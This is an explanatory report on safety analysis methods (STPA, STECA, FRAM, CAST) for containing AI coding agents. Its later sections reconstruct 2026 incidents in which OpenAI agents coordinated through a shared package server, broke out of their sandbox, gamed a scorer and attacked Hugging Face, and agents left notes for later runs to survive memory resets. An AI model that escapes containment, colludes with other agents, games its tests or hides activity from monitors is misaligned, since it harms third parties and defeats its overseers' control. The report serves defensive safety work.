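Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Yang compared four AI judges, language models that read an action and decide whether to allow it, with 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.1 per cent of the harmful actions. They both missed 5.2 per cent (29 of 560), so each judge missed about half of the actions that the other missed.

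The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent. The rules and one of those judges together missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of a layer. The two invented barriers that share a list of addresses count as about one and a half layers.

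Nobody knows exactly why the judges fail together. They may share a weakness from similar training, or some actions may be hard for any judge. Yang's estimates of how much case difficulty explains range from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method. Using a second judge from another supplier helped little in the comparisons with reliable records.

The experiment also suggests that testing safeguards separately can lead a company to spend money on the wrong safeguard. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate, counting actions sent to a person as misses, fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

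The measured miss rate also depends heavily on how the evaluator counts such referrals. One judge missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8 per cent if it did not. The lower figure holds only if the person makes the right decision. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a large literature finding that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, because they tire of alarms, come to depend on the machine or lose their own skills.

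Yang found no link in the data between failures of the rules and failures of the judges, but does not claim to have shown that they fail independently. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a separate set of cases about cloud services and similar infrastructure, so a safeguard can fail independently and still be poor. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test, and Yang warns companies not to treat the result as evidence of protection against one who does.

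John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write separate programs from one specification, in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, which also found substantial shared failure. Diversity helped, but the failures were still far from independent. A company that asks one coding agent to write both its network rule and its firewall settings may therefore have two barriers with the same mistake.

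Shared failure modes also weaken the case for combining methods of training a safe model. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai checked seven real techniques against seven possible failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, so it does not show how often containment safeguards fail together.

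Using several layers of defence still makes sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends multiple independent layers, but cautions that they are unlikely to be enough on their own. The hard part is ensuring that the layers are independent, which a company can't establish by counting its safeguards.

### Agents that search for gaps

Even the estimate of 11 uncaught breaches is too low if an agent searches for gaps or passes on what it finds. The calculation treats the 100,000 runs as independent trials in which the agent makes one attempt and learns nothing.

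Wrong settings already break that assumption. A mistake in the list of addresses remains until somebody corrects it, so a barrier that fails in 1 per cent of runs may fail in 1,000 runs in a row and then work perfectly for a year. The long-term average is the same, but a company that judges its barriers by a month without failures will overestimate them.

An agent can also try more than once. If it makes 50 attempts in a run and each has an independent 0.001081 chance of getting past both barriers, at least one will succeed in about 5 per cent of runs, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a single attempt. An agent that learns from each refusal would succeed more often. Repeated attempts also give the monitor more chances to detect the agent, but only if it reports blocked attempts as well as successful ones.

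Communication between runs makes the estimate almost meaningless, because the chance that one agent finds a gap is then a very poor guide to how many later agents will get through it. Agents at both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute left messages that other agents found. Suppose one of the billing company's agents gets out through a gap that the monitor does not recognise, and leaves a note about it in a shared folder. If the next 1,000 agents read the note before anyone closes the gap, there may be 1,000 uncaught breaches, because the monitor will miss the same kind of traffic every time.

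The figure of 11 therefore applies only to an agent that never looks for a way out. The company can still use it to compare two designs, since a shared list of addresses is worse than separate lists whether or not the agent is searching. But a safety case should not give it as the expected number of breaches.

### Objections to methods made for hardware

Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. Engineers developed them for parts, such as valves, that fail at random and at measurable rates. Looking for random failures does not help find the design faults that make software fail. Khlaaf adds that FMEA covers only component defects, and that engineers meant it as one part of a wider assessment. Software versions of FMEA exist, but they mostly concern low-level industrial controllers. Khlaaf recommends starting from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard,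 from which Boston and colleagues took their severity levels.

This objection is strong against the invented figure of 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how often a network rule fails per run, and a rule with a wrong address fails every time the agent tries that address. The objection is much weaker against a table without scores or a list of cut sets, because neither needs a failure rate. An engineer can write down that the package server might fetch web pages and that the monitor would then be the only safeguard left, and both statements are useful whatever the probability.

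Koessler and Schuett had similar doubts. They considered more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. They left out most methods for hardware reliability and said that fault trees and event trees on their own "may be too simplistic", because they reduce complicated causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. They included bow-ties, which have a similar weakness, because bow-ties focus attention on safeguards.

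Their review concerned catastrophes involving competition between companies, politics and society, and a tree of component failures would be a poor guide to those. Whether an agent can get past a firewall is a much narrower problem. They also wrote that companies should reconsider the hardware methods if they began using one AI system to keep a dangerous one in check, and methods for studying human error if employees had to oversee a dangerous system. AI monitors and approval requests are now common, so by those criteria both kinds of method are worth reconsidering.

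More recently, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered all five methods for analysing a coding agent inside an AI company, but chose methods based on control and interaction instead. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties need a clear triggering event, and control may be lost gradually without one. HAZOP needs well-defined steps with a clear purpose, and FMEA deals badly with risks that arise from how components interact.

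These are good reasons not to use the methods alone, but weaker reasons to avoid them entirely, because many containment failures do have a clear trigger, such as the first connection to an outside address. The need for a clear purpose also suggests that the methods work best on components with explicit specifications. Kroll and Berzins note that the specification of an AI system is often implicit in its training data, so a team that gave the model its own row in an FMEA table would struggle to say what counts as a failure. A firewall, a package server and a stop switch either have specifications already or can be given them quickly.

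The deleted invoices are a harder case. The test script ran, the credentials worked and the database carried out a valid command, so a table of component failures would not include the deletion. A HAZOP team might have found the problem by asking what the script could write to other than the practice database, but only if the study had included the script.

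## Analysing control and interaction: STPA, STECA and FRAM

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around cases like the deleted invoices, in which components cause harm through their interactions, even if none of them fails. Her theory led to two methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and STECA. Engineers use STECA to examine plans. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed a third method, FRAM, which concerns ordinary variation in daily work.

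### Accidents without a broken part

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had written them into the software requirements. No part was broken, but the software treated one of these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

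Engineers have traditionally analysed each part of a system separately and combined the results, as they do with FMEA and fault trees. This works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and do not influence one another through feedback. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact, so engineers cannot establish it by analysing each part alone. For example, whether a package server is safe depends on who can send it requests and what it connects to.

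Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which no airline could ensure by flying its own planes well. A controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands, or control actions, to a process and receives feedback. From the feedback it forms a process model, its picture of the state of the process. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the lander's crash in these terms, saying that the computer gave the shutdown command in the air because its process model showed the spacecraft as already on the ground.

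Missing feedback can cause as much trouble as false feedback. Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the real aircraft had the same pedals. The simulator did not show the nose dipping slightly as the aircraft stopped, so the pilots braked longer and harder. A responder who ends an agent's run and receives no confirmation is in a similar position.

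Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. This is a strong claim from people who teach the method, and readers cannot check it in their handbook, which deliberately omits references.

### STPA, from losses to loss scenarios

An STPA team begins by listing losses, the outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. The billing company might list the disclosure of customer data and the destruction of invoices. The team then looks for hazards, the states that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the agent can finish a harmful action before anyone can stop it. The team restates this hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the company must be able to stop a harmful action before the agent finishes it.

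The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. At the billing company, the responder controls the agent through one command, "end the run", and receives feedback from the monitor. The developer controls the agent through tickets, and the security team controls it through the network rule. An arrow missing from the diagram is already a finding. For example, if the security team sets the network rule but never learns what the agent requests, it cannot know whether the rule still fits.

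For each control action, the team works through four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Way in which a command can be unsafe | Example for stopping the agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it. | The agent is sending customer data to an outside address, and the responder lets the run continue. |
| Giving it causes harm. | The responder ends the run halfway through a database update and leaves the records inconsistent. |
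| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The responder ends the run after the data has left the company. |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | The responder suspends the agent but lets it resume before anyone has closed the gap. |

Finally, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how such a thing could happen. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal procedure for this step, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to expose gaps. The procedure follows a command round the control loop. For a stop that comes too late, it could produce these four scenarios:

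- The responder receives a correct alarm in time but has to wait for a manager's approval.
- The alarm arrives late, because the monitor examines a session only after it has ended.
- The responder gives the command in time, but the command waits in a queue until the agent finishes its current step.
- The run ends in time, but a program that the agent started keeps sending data.

In the last two cases the responder did everything right. A company that only asked whether its staff reacted quickly enough would miss both.

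### A requirement for the late stop

The team can derive a requirement by adding up the delays. The company prevents a loss only if it can detect the action, decide on a stop and carry it out in less time than the agent needs to do irreversible harm. Suppose the alarm takes 30 minutes to reach the responder, the manager's approval takes 15 minutes and the command takes one minute to take effect, for a total of 46 minutes. The alarm's delay is realistic, since Carlucci and colleagues take a figure of about 30 minutes from OpenAI's public description of its monitoring.

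Ending the run 46 minutes after the agent acts is soon enough if the agent is deleting old files and the company has an hour before it loses the backup too, but too late if the agent is copying customer data to an outside address, which takes two minutes. Removing the approval would still leave 31 minutes, and telling people to hurry wouldn't solve the problem, so the requirement has to concern the system's design: *the sandbox must hold any transfer of customer data until a check outside the agent has approved it.* For deletions, the company can keep the alarm and set a written limit of 60 minutes from the agent's action to the end of the run.

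Carlucci and colleagues write their constraints in three layers, which also suits this case. The first prevents the hazard. The second specifies how the system should respond if the hazard arises anyway, for instance by slowing the agent down or holding back its output when its overseers fall behind. The third covers recovery after a loss, which involves stopping the agent, checking everything it did while nobody could keep up, repairing the damage and changing the design before it runs again. Their first-layer constraint needs rewording before anyone can test it, because it requires the delay in oversight to be shorter than the system's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed.

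### STPA inside AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues (June 2026) applied STPA to a coding agent that works inside a generic AI developer. They took the developer's safeguards from public frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws, so the developer is a composite that may not match any real company. For example, its half-hour delay comes from OpenAI, and the figure of about thirty case summaries reviewed each week comes from Anthropic.

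Their control structure has three controllers: safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent itself, which changes the company's code. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second copy of it sorted them into about 30 general types. Several would be useful at the billing company. In one, an engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps the access because it still holds a credential from before the change. In another, a controller becomes less vigilant because someone else is supposedly watching.

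None of the 22 entries concerns a command that ends too soon or lasts too long, presumably because ending a run has no duration. A suspension lasts for some time and can end too soon, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An analyst who had listed "suspend all evaluations" as a control action would have had to consider this, so the choice of commands matters as much as the four questions.

A year earlier, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed an internal agent that runs research experiments and might try to smuggle out the company's code. The scenario came from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues. Mylius lists 14 entities, including two AI monitors, a human auditor and a second model that edits suspicious code. Mylius concentrated on the loss of intellectual property, whereas Carlucci and colleagues looked mainly at the company's loss of control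 over its own code and infrastructure.

Both analyses include a shutdown that comes too late, but Mylius traces the delay to the organisation. The responsible team detects an attempt to send data out but holds off on stopping the run because the company wants the research finished. The team persuades itself that extra monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. To prevent this, the company would have to let the responder end the run without asking the people who want it to continue. A faster alarm would not help, because the team has already detected the attempt and the stop command works.

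The agreement between the two studies is only weak confirmation, because anyone who applies the four questions to a stop command will write "too late" in the third row. The causes are more informative, and they differ between the studies.

In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, so that information survives when the company resets its memory. This is close to what happened in 2026, when agents left messages for later runs. The similarity supports the method, but nobody has counted how many scenarios from such analyses never occur.

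Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius compares its results with Korbak and colleagues' sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, so STPA could be expected to find an additional cause or two. Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have missed them. The best evidence on how much effort STPA takes comes from outside AI safety. A Google pilot on the reliability of its services took modest effort, with two engineers working part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgement was made with hindsight.

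*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a table of prompts for their own analyses, listing ways in which AI can disrupt each part of a control loop. For example, a controller may assume that the AI is less capable than it is, or may need to predict what a fast system will do because there is no time to react. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency's chat monitor and found it easy to use, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it works. They left out systems with several interacting agents, so the table offers little help with linked runs.

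### Requirements that software can enforce

A requirement protects the company only if something enforces it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to enforce one, using the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. Without any attacker or tool failure, the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, including the nature of the treatment.

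One study adapted STPA to derive the requirement that an agent's emails about an event contain only essential details unless the user agrees to more. Because a model might interpret "essential" in many ways, the study translated the requirement into a rule about data: event details must be kept from people not attending, and the email tool may not receive anything that must be kept from the recipient. Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs, allowing some automatically, blocking others, and leaving the doubtful ones to the user.

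Doshi and colleagues described this design in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, the checker quickly found leaks. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The result covers only sequences of limited length. It also depends on correct labels, because a rule about private data cannot protect an appointment that somebody has labelled public. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

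The billing company could write a requirement in the same form: data from the live database may not pass to any tool that sends information outside. It would then have to decide who labels the data. That decision is also a job for an STPA team, because a wrong label gives false feedback to the software that checks the rule.

### STECA and the gaps in a written plan

An organisation can look for missing controls before it has built anything. In a 2015 thesis at MIT, C. H. Fleming developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which requires only a written description of who will control what. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety duty and whether the controllers coordinate.

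AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from published safety frameworks, risk reports, system cards and laws. They gave each control relationship a row listing the controller, the action, the process under control and the feedback. They recorded anything the sources did not mention as absent, except for practices so universal that they assumed them to be in place. They then compared the resulting requirements with other research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and classed each one as evidenced, violated or unknown. Developers can use the unknowns to see what they would have to disclose to settle the matter.

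The first pass produced 21 rows and about 50 completeness or consistency items. Enforcement was well documented. Public sources describe access controls, sandboxes, several stages of monitoring and code review, and most questions about these were quantitative, such as whether a review after 30 minutes is soon enough or whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code.

Ownership of policy was much harder to trace. Four control actions have no named owner:

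- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model that the company no longer trusts;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The same problem affects safeguards that do have an owner. For instance, the sources describe the sandbox and the list of permitted commands, but not who writes the policy they enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve a hundred small exceptions without noticing that the exceptions together open up the system. The billing company's package server would produce a similar row, because the infrastructure engineers keep it running but nobody decides what it may fetch.

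Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance of authority. An executive responsible for safety can widen deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they found no named counterpart with the authority to narrow it. This finding is less clear-cut because their table also lists decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment among the executive's powers. There is still no named person who can pull back a model that is already in use, which is a serious gap because responders need that authority during an incident. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after its most serious alerts fills part of this gap.

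These findings all concern documents, and a company may have an owner for every policy but see no reason to publish the names. Outsiders cannot give it credit for owners it does not name, however. Two of the four actions without a named owner, the assessments of catastrophic risk and the incident reports, are legal duties in California, so it seems reasonable to expect a company to say who carries them out.

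### FRAM and ordinary variation

Daily work varies even when everybody has a clear job and every command works. For example, a developer writes a vague ticket late on a Friday, the agent produces a slightly broader change than necessary, the reviewer has twelve other changes to read, and the monitor's risk score arrives after the code has gone live. Each of these is normal, but together they can let a dangerous change through.

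Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to study such combinations. The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects. For code review, the input is the proposed change, the output is the approved code, a precondition might be that the tests have finished, the resource is the reviewer's attention, the control is the review policy and the time is the deadline. The analyst then links the functions in a diagram, since the output of one is often an input or a control for another. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) also uses code review as its example, and notes that such a diagram does not show the detailed control structure inside each activity.

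Resonance is the amplification that can occur when variation spreads along these links. *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community* (2017) explains that resonance depends on the variation that later functions do not absorb. For example, a vague ticket does no harm unless the reviewer is too busy to ask what it means.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions at their generic developer: writing tickets and supervising the agent, generating code, integrating it, monitoring, supplying computers, and setting policy. In their diagram, policy affects the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitor, so a change in policy weakens or strengthens all four together. Anthropic and OpenAI say their monitoring takes place after a session has ended, so the reviewer may have to decide without the monitor's score.

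They then asked what would happen if several functions were all at the weaker end of their acceptable limits, and identified four patterns.

### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

Workload, false alarms and growing trust can gradually weaken several safeguards at once. Under these pressures, staff might reasonably grant one more exception to a permission, remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and leave the review policy unchanged while the volume of agent-written code grows.

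A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to see from inside one team. Suppose the developer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes. One dangerous change in 1,000 (0.1³) then gets past all three. If each team's miss rate doubles to 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 (0.2³) get past all three, so the company's miss rate rises eightfold. If the teams tend to miss the same changes, the company's miss rate was already higher than one in 1,000.

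Leveson described the general process that leads to accidents before anyone applied it to AI. In Barrett and colleagues' summary, organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and the people in charge keep an outdated picture of a system that has changed. Weaknesses accumulate until several together allow some event to cause an accident. Repairing only what set off the accident leaves the other weaknesses in place. Leveson recommends auditing the controls regularly and reviewing them whenever the system changes.

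A new model can suddenly open a gap in the safeguards, because the company calibrated its monitoring and review to the old model's behaviour and abilities. This pattern has the clearest real example so far. In July 2026, a month after the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, agents at the UK AI Security Institute misused open internet access that the institute had accepted for earlier models. This happened in a test, not an internal coding job, but the institute had likewise kept the same safeguards when the model changed.

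Agent-written code can also become the standard for judging later code. The agent reads the existing code before each task, and over months it writes a growing share of that code, including the tests and documentation. If the billing company's agent once wrote a test that treats 29 February as 1 March, later agents will take the test as correct and reviewers will see that everything passes, without anyone having tampered with the safeguard.

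In the fourth pattern, the explanation that accompanies a change influences how a reviewer checks it. A reviewer who reads that the agent "removed a redundant permission check" will tend to look for confirmation that the check was redundant. Time pressure makes this worse but does not cause it, so a careful reviewer with plenty of time is still at risk. The mechanism is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how strong it is. A company could do so fairly easily by giving some reviewers the code without the explanation.

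### Limits of the three methods

Hollnagel intended FRAM for analysing work as people actually do it, which an analyst has to observe. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from published descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They acknowledge that they have not shown that any of the four patterns occurs at a particular company. They sensibly discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

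FRAM also assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards, which is often untrue in containment. It treats variation as the result of people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. The four patterns can arise without an opponent, but an agent that searches for a way round a blocked connection, as some of OpenAI's did, will find the weak spots left by drift much sooner than anyone would by chance. An analyst should therefore treat drift as an opportunity for such an agent, and use another method to work out what the agent could do with it. Even without an opponent, FRAM fits AI awkwardly because it normally assumes that technology varies little. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption for the agent in their analysis.

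Different analysts will get different results from all three methods, because they have to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. The contrast between Mylius's 14 entities and the three controllers in the later study shows how much these choices can vary. This is a reason to have a second team, preferably unconnected to the first, repeat an important analysis. The literature on AI is still too small to provide much independent repetition. Sean Fillingham, for instance, worked on both the study by Barrett and colleagues and the one by Carlucci and colleagues.

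Using language models in the analysis adds another source of variation. Mylius hopes that they will make systematic analysis cheaper. In the 2026 study, researchers used them to draft loss scenarios and suggest FRAM patterns, and checked the output, but they warn that this help can skew which possibilities people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the analysis tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, tampered system descriptions, and reports issued with unresolved errors.

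None of this establishes what a company should repair first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, because public documents contain no figures on how often these problems occur. A company's own incident records and review statistics would help. The billing company has neither for its newly installed agent, but it can still start with the losses it could not reverse. It would then deal with the route by which customer data could leave before the deletion of files that have a backup.

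## Investigating containment failures after they happen

After a containment failure, investigators work back from what happened to decide what to repair, whereas engineers analysing a new agent have to imagine how its safeguards might fail. Accounts published by OpenAI and Anthropic show how difficult such investigations are. OpenAI investigated how its agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the company later withdrew part of its explanation for the others.

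### The steps of an investigation

Suppose the billing company discovers on a Monday that its agent fetched a web page through the package server the week before. An investigation would have six steps.

1. Preserve the records. Somebody copies the agent's logs, the server's logs and the settings of both before anyone restarts or repairs anything.
2. Build a timeline. It gives the time of each event and the time at which each person learned of it.
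3. Mark where each safeguard could have interrupted events. The monitor might have reported the unusual request, and the responder might have ended the run.
4. Separate the causes. The trigger was a test that the agent could not get to pass. The enabling condition was a server that fetched any page on request. The organisational cause was that nobody was responsible for what the server could reach.
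5. Test what would have changed the outcome, if possible by repeating the run with one thing altered.
6. State what nobody examined, so that readers do not mistake a gap in the inquiry for a finding that nothing was wrong.

If the company only rewrote the failing test that triggered the incident, the server would still fetch pages for the next agent that got stuck.

Investigators building a timeline have to decide how far to trust each source. Raftari sorts evidence about the 2026 incidents into three levels: first-hand accounts and technical reports, reputable journalism that attributes its claims, and unverified material such as AI-generated summaries. Investigators can use the lowest level to raise questions but not to establish facts. Raftari found no public technical report from Google on the Gemini case and so treats the explanation of it as provisional. First-hand accounts have a drawback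 too, because the companies whose safeguards failed wrote much of the record.

### Which records to keep

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's prompts or reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that links possible causes to the records an investigator would need to check them. The framework sorts these causes into three groups, which also fit the July incident.

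| Group | What it covers | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, the harness | Training had rewarded some agents for using unintended tools. |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Some tasks were impossible, and all the agents shared a package server. |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Agents wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts. |

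Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to describe something observable in an agent's behaviour. They do not assume that agents think as people do, and they warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at an action.

They recommend keeping logs for every component, a history of changes to the system, and details of each tool, including its state before, during and after the agent used it. The tool records would matter most at the billing company, because the agent's log would show that the agent requested and received a page, but not the server setting that made this possible.

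Without such records, investigators may be unable to choose between two explanations that call for different fixes. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway.

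Logs also have to be kept until someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. They suggest that companies set a default retention period, extend it when an investigation begins, and use longer periods for risky uses. Logs may need to be kept for months. One incident in Anthropic's own tests took place in January 2026 and came to light in August, by which time a 30-day limit would have destroyed the evidence.

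All three groups of causes concern the agent and its situation. A decision by on-call staff to let a run continue does not fit well into any of them, so an investigator needs a second method for analysing the decisions of the people in charge.

### CAST and the people in charge

Leveson developed an investigative counterpart to STPA called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Investigators draw a control structure, as in STPA, but for the system as it was when the accident happened. For each controller, from software to senior management, they establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its decision seemed sensible at the time. Then they look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication between teams or changes that nobody reviewed.

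CAST does not aim to find a single root cause or a culprit. Investigators who conclude that "the responder made a mistake" can propose no repair except a better responder. It is more useful to find, for example, that the responder had no authority to stop the run, because the company can change that.

### OpenAI's missed opportunities

OpenAI's account of how its package server became a way out of containment is detailed enough to show where someone could have intervened. The last column of this table is an inference from that account.

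| Date in 2026 | What happened | What could have interrupted it |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents exchange messages through the server and reach the internet. An internal team notices. | A duty to report such behaviour to the incident responders |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation, which continues. | A rule that pauses the run until somebody has explained the activity |
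| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that the server has been under an intruder's control. | An alarm when a new administrator account appears |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt server. | A test of whether a capable agent could still get out |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning and outside connections |
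| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack. | An earlier comparison of the two companies' records |

According to OpenAI, responders found on 27 June that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Nobody noticed for another eight days that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server on 26 June.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Tracing the alert to a cyber evaluation may have reassured them, because such evaluations are supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. A CAST team would ask the staff why they gave that advice. It would also ask whether anyone had told them about the observations in May, who had the authority to stop the run and what would have been lost by stopping it.

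The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that responders knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which may have looked like proof that the repairs had worked. The first successful connection came about 35 hours later. OpenAI had kept the server between its agents and the internet, so any flaw that responders had missed could open the route again. OpenAI removed the server from this research environment only after 20 July.

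By then, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a weekly review of logs would have been too slow to stop them.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the attack's timeline that the other was missing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's responders found the link on 20 July, when they examined files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also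 come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Most of the trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). But hard tasks keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. These figures are not enough to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of extra time.

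OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the attack seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret answers themselves. They considered these answers unusable because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that such a scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

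Which fix would work depends partly on which explanation is correct. Removing answers from public websites would help if the agents were looking for answers, but not if they were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough in either case, because the agents had already been told to use only the intended method. Under both explanations, an agent with an impossible task had no acceptable way to finish. Raftari recommends providing one, such as reporting that it is blocked or asking for help.

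Several conditions allowed individual cheating to become a joint attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and the shared server let them see traces of one another's activity. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had also trained during the weeks when an earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available.

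Training is a plausible cause of the behaviour, since it rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in cases such as the timestamp task, but OpenAI's review of past runs does not prove the connection. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would benefit from ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI does not report running any.

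### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

That is OpenAI's own judgement, and the company already knew what the agents had done when it assessed the monitoring. It also publishes no false-alarm rate, and that rate matters when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If one run in 1,000 set off a false alarm, 50,000 runs would produce about 50, and staff used to dismissing false alarms might dismiss a real one.

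An alarm alone also does not prevent a breach. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so the new rule on pausing unexplained activity after 30 minutes may matter more than the faster notification.

The events of 19 July offer a rough test of that rule. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. If the alert had reached the right teams immediately and they had paused the run after 30 minutes, they would have done so about two hours before the first of these steps, which OpenAI dates to 14:43. This assumes that the alert would have been rated among the most serious, which nobody can know now.

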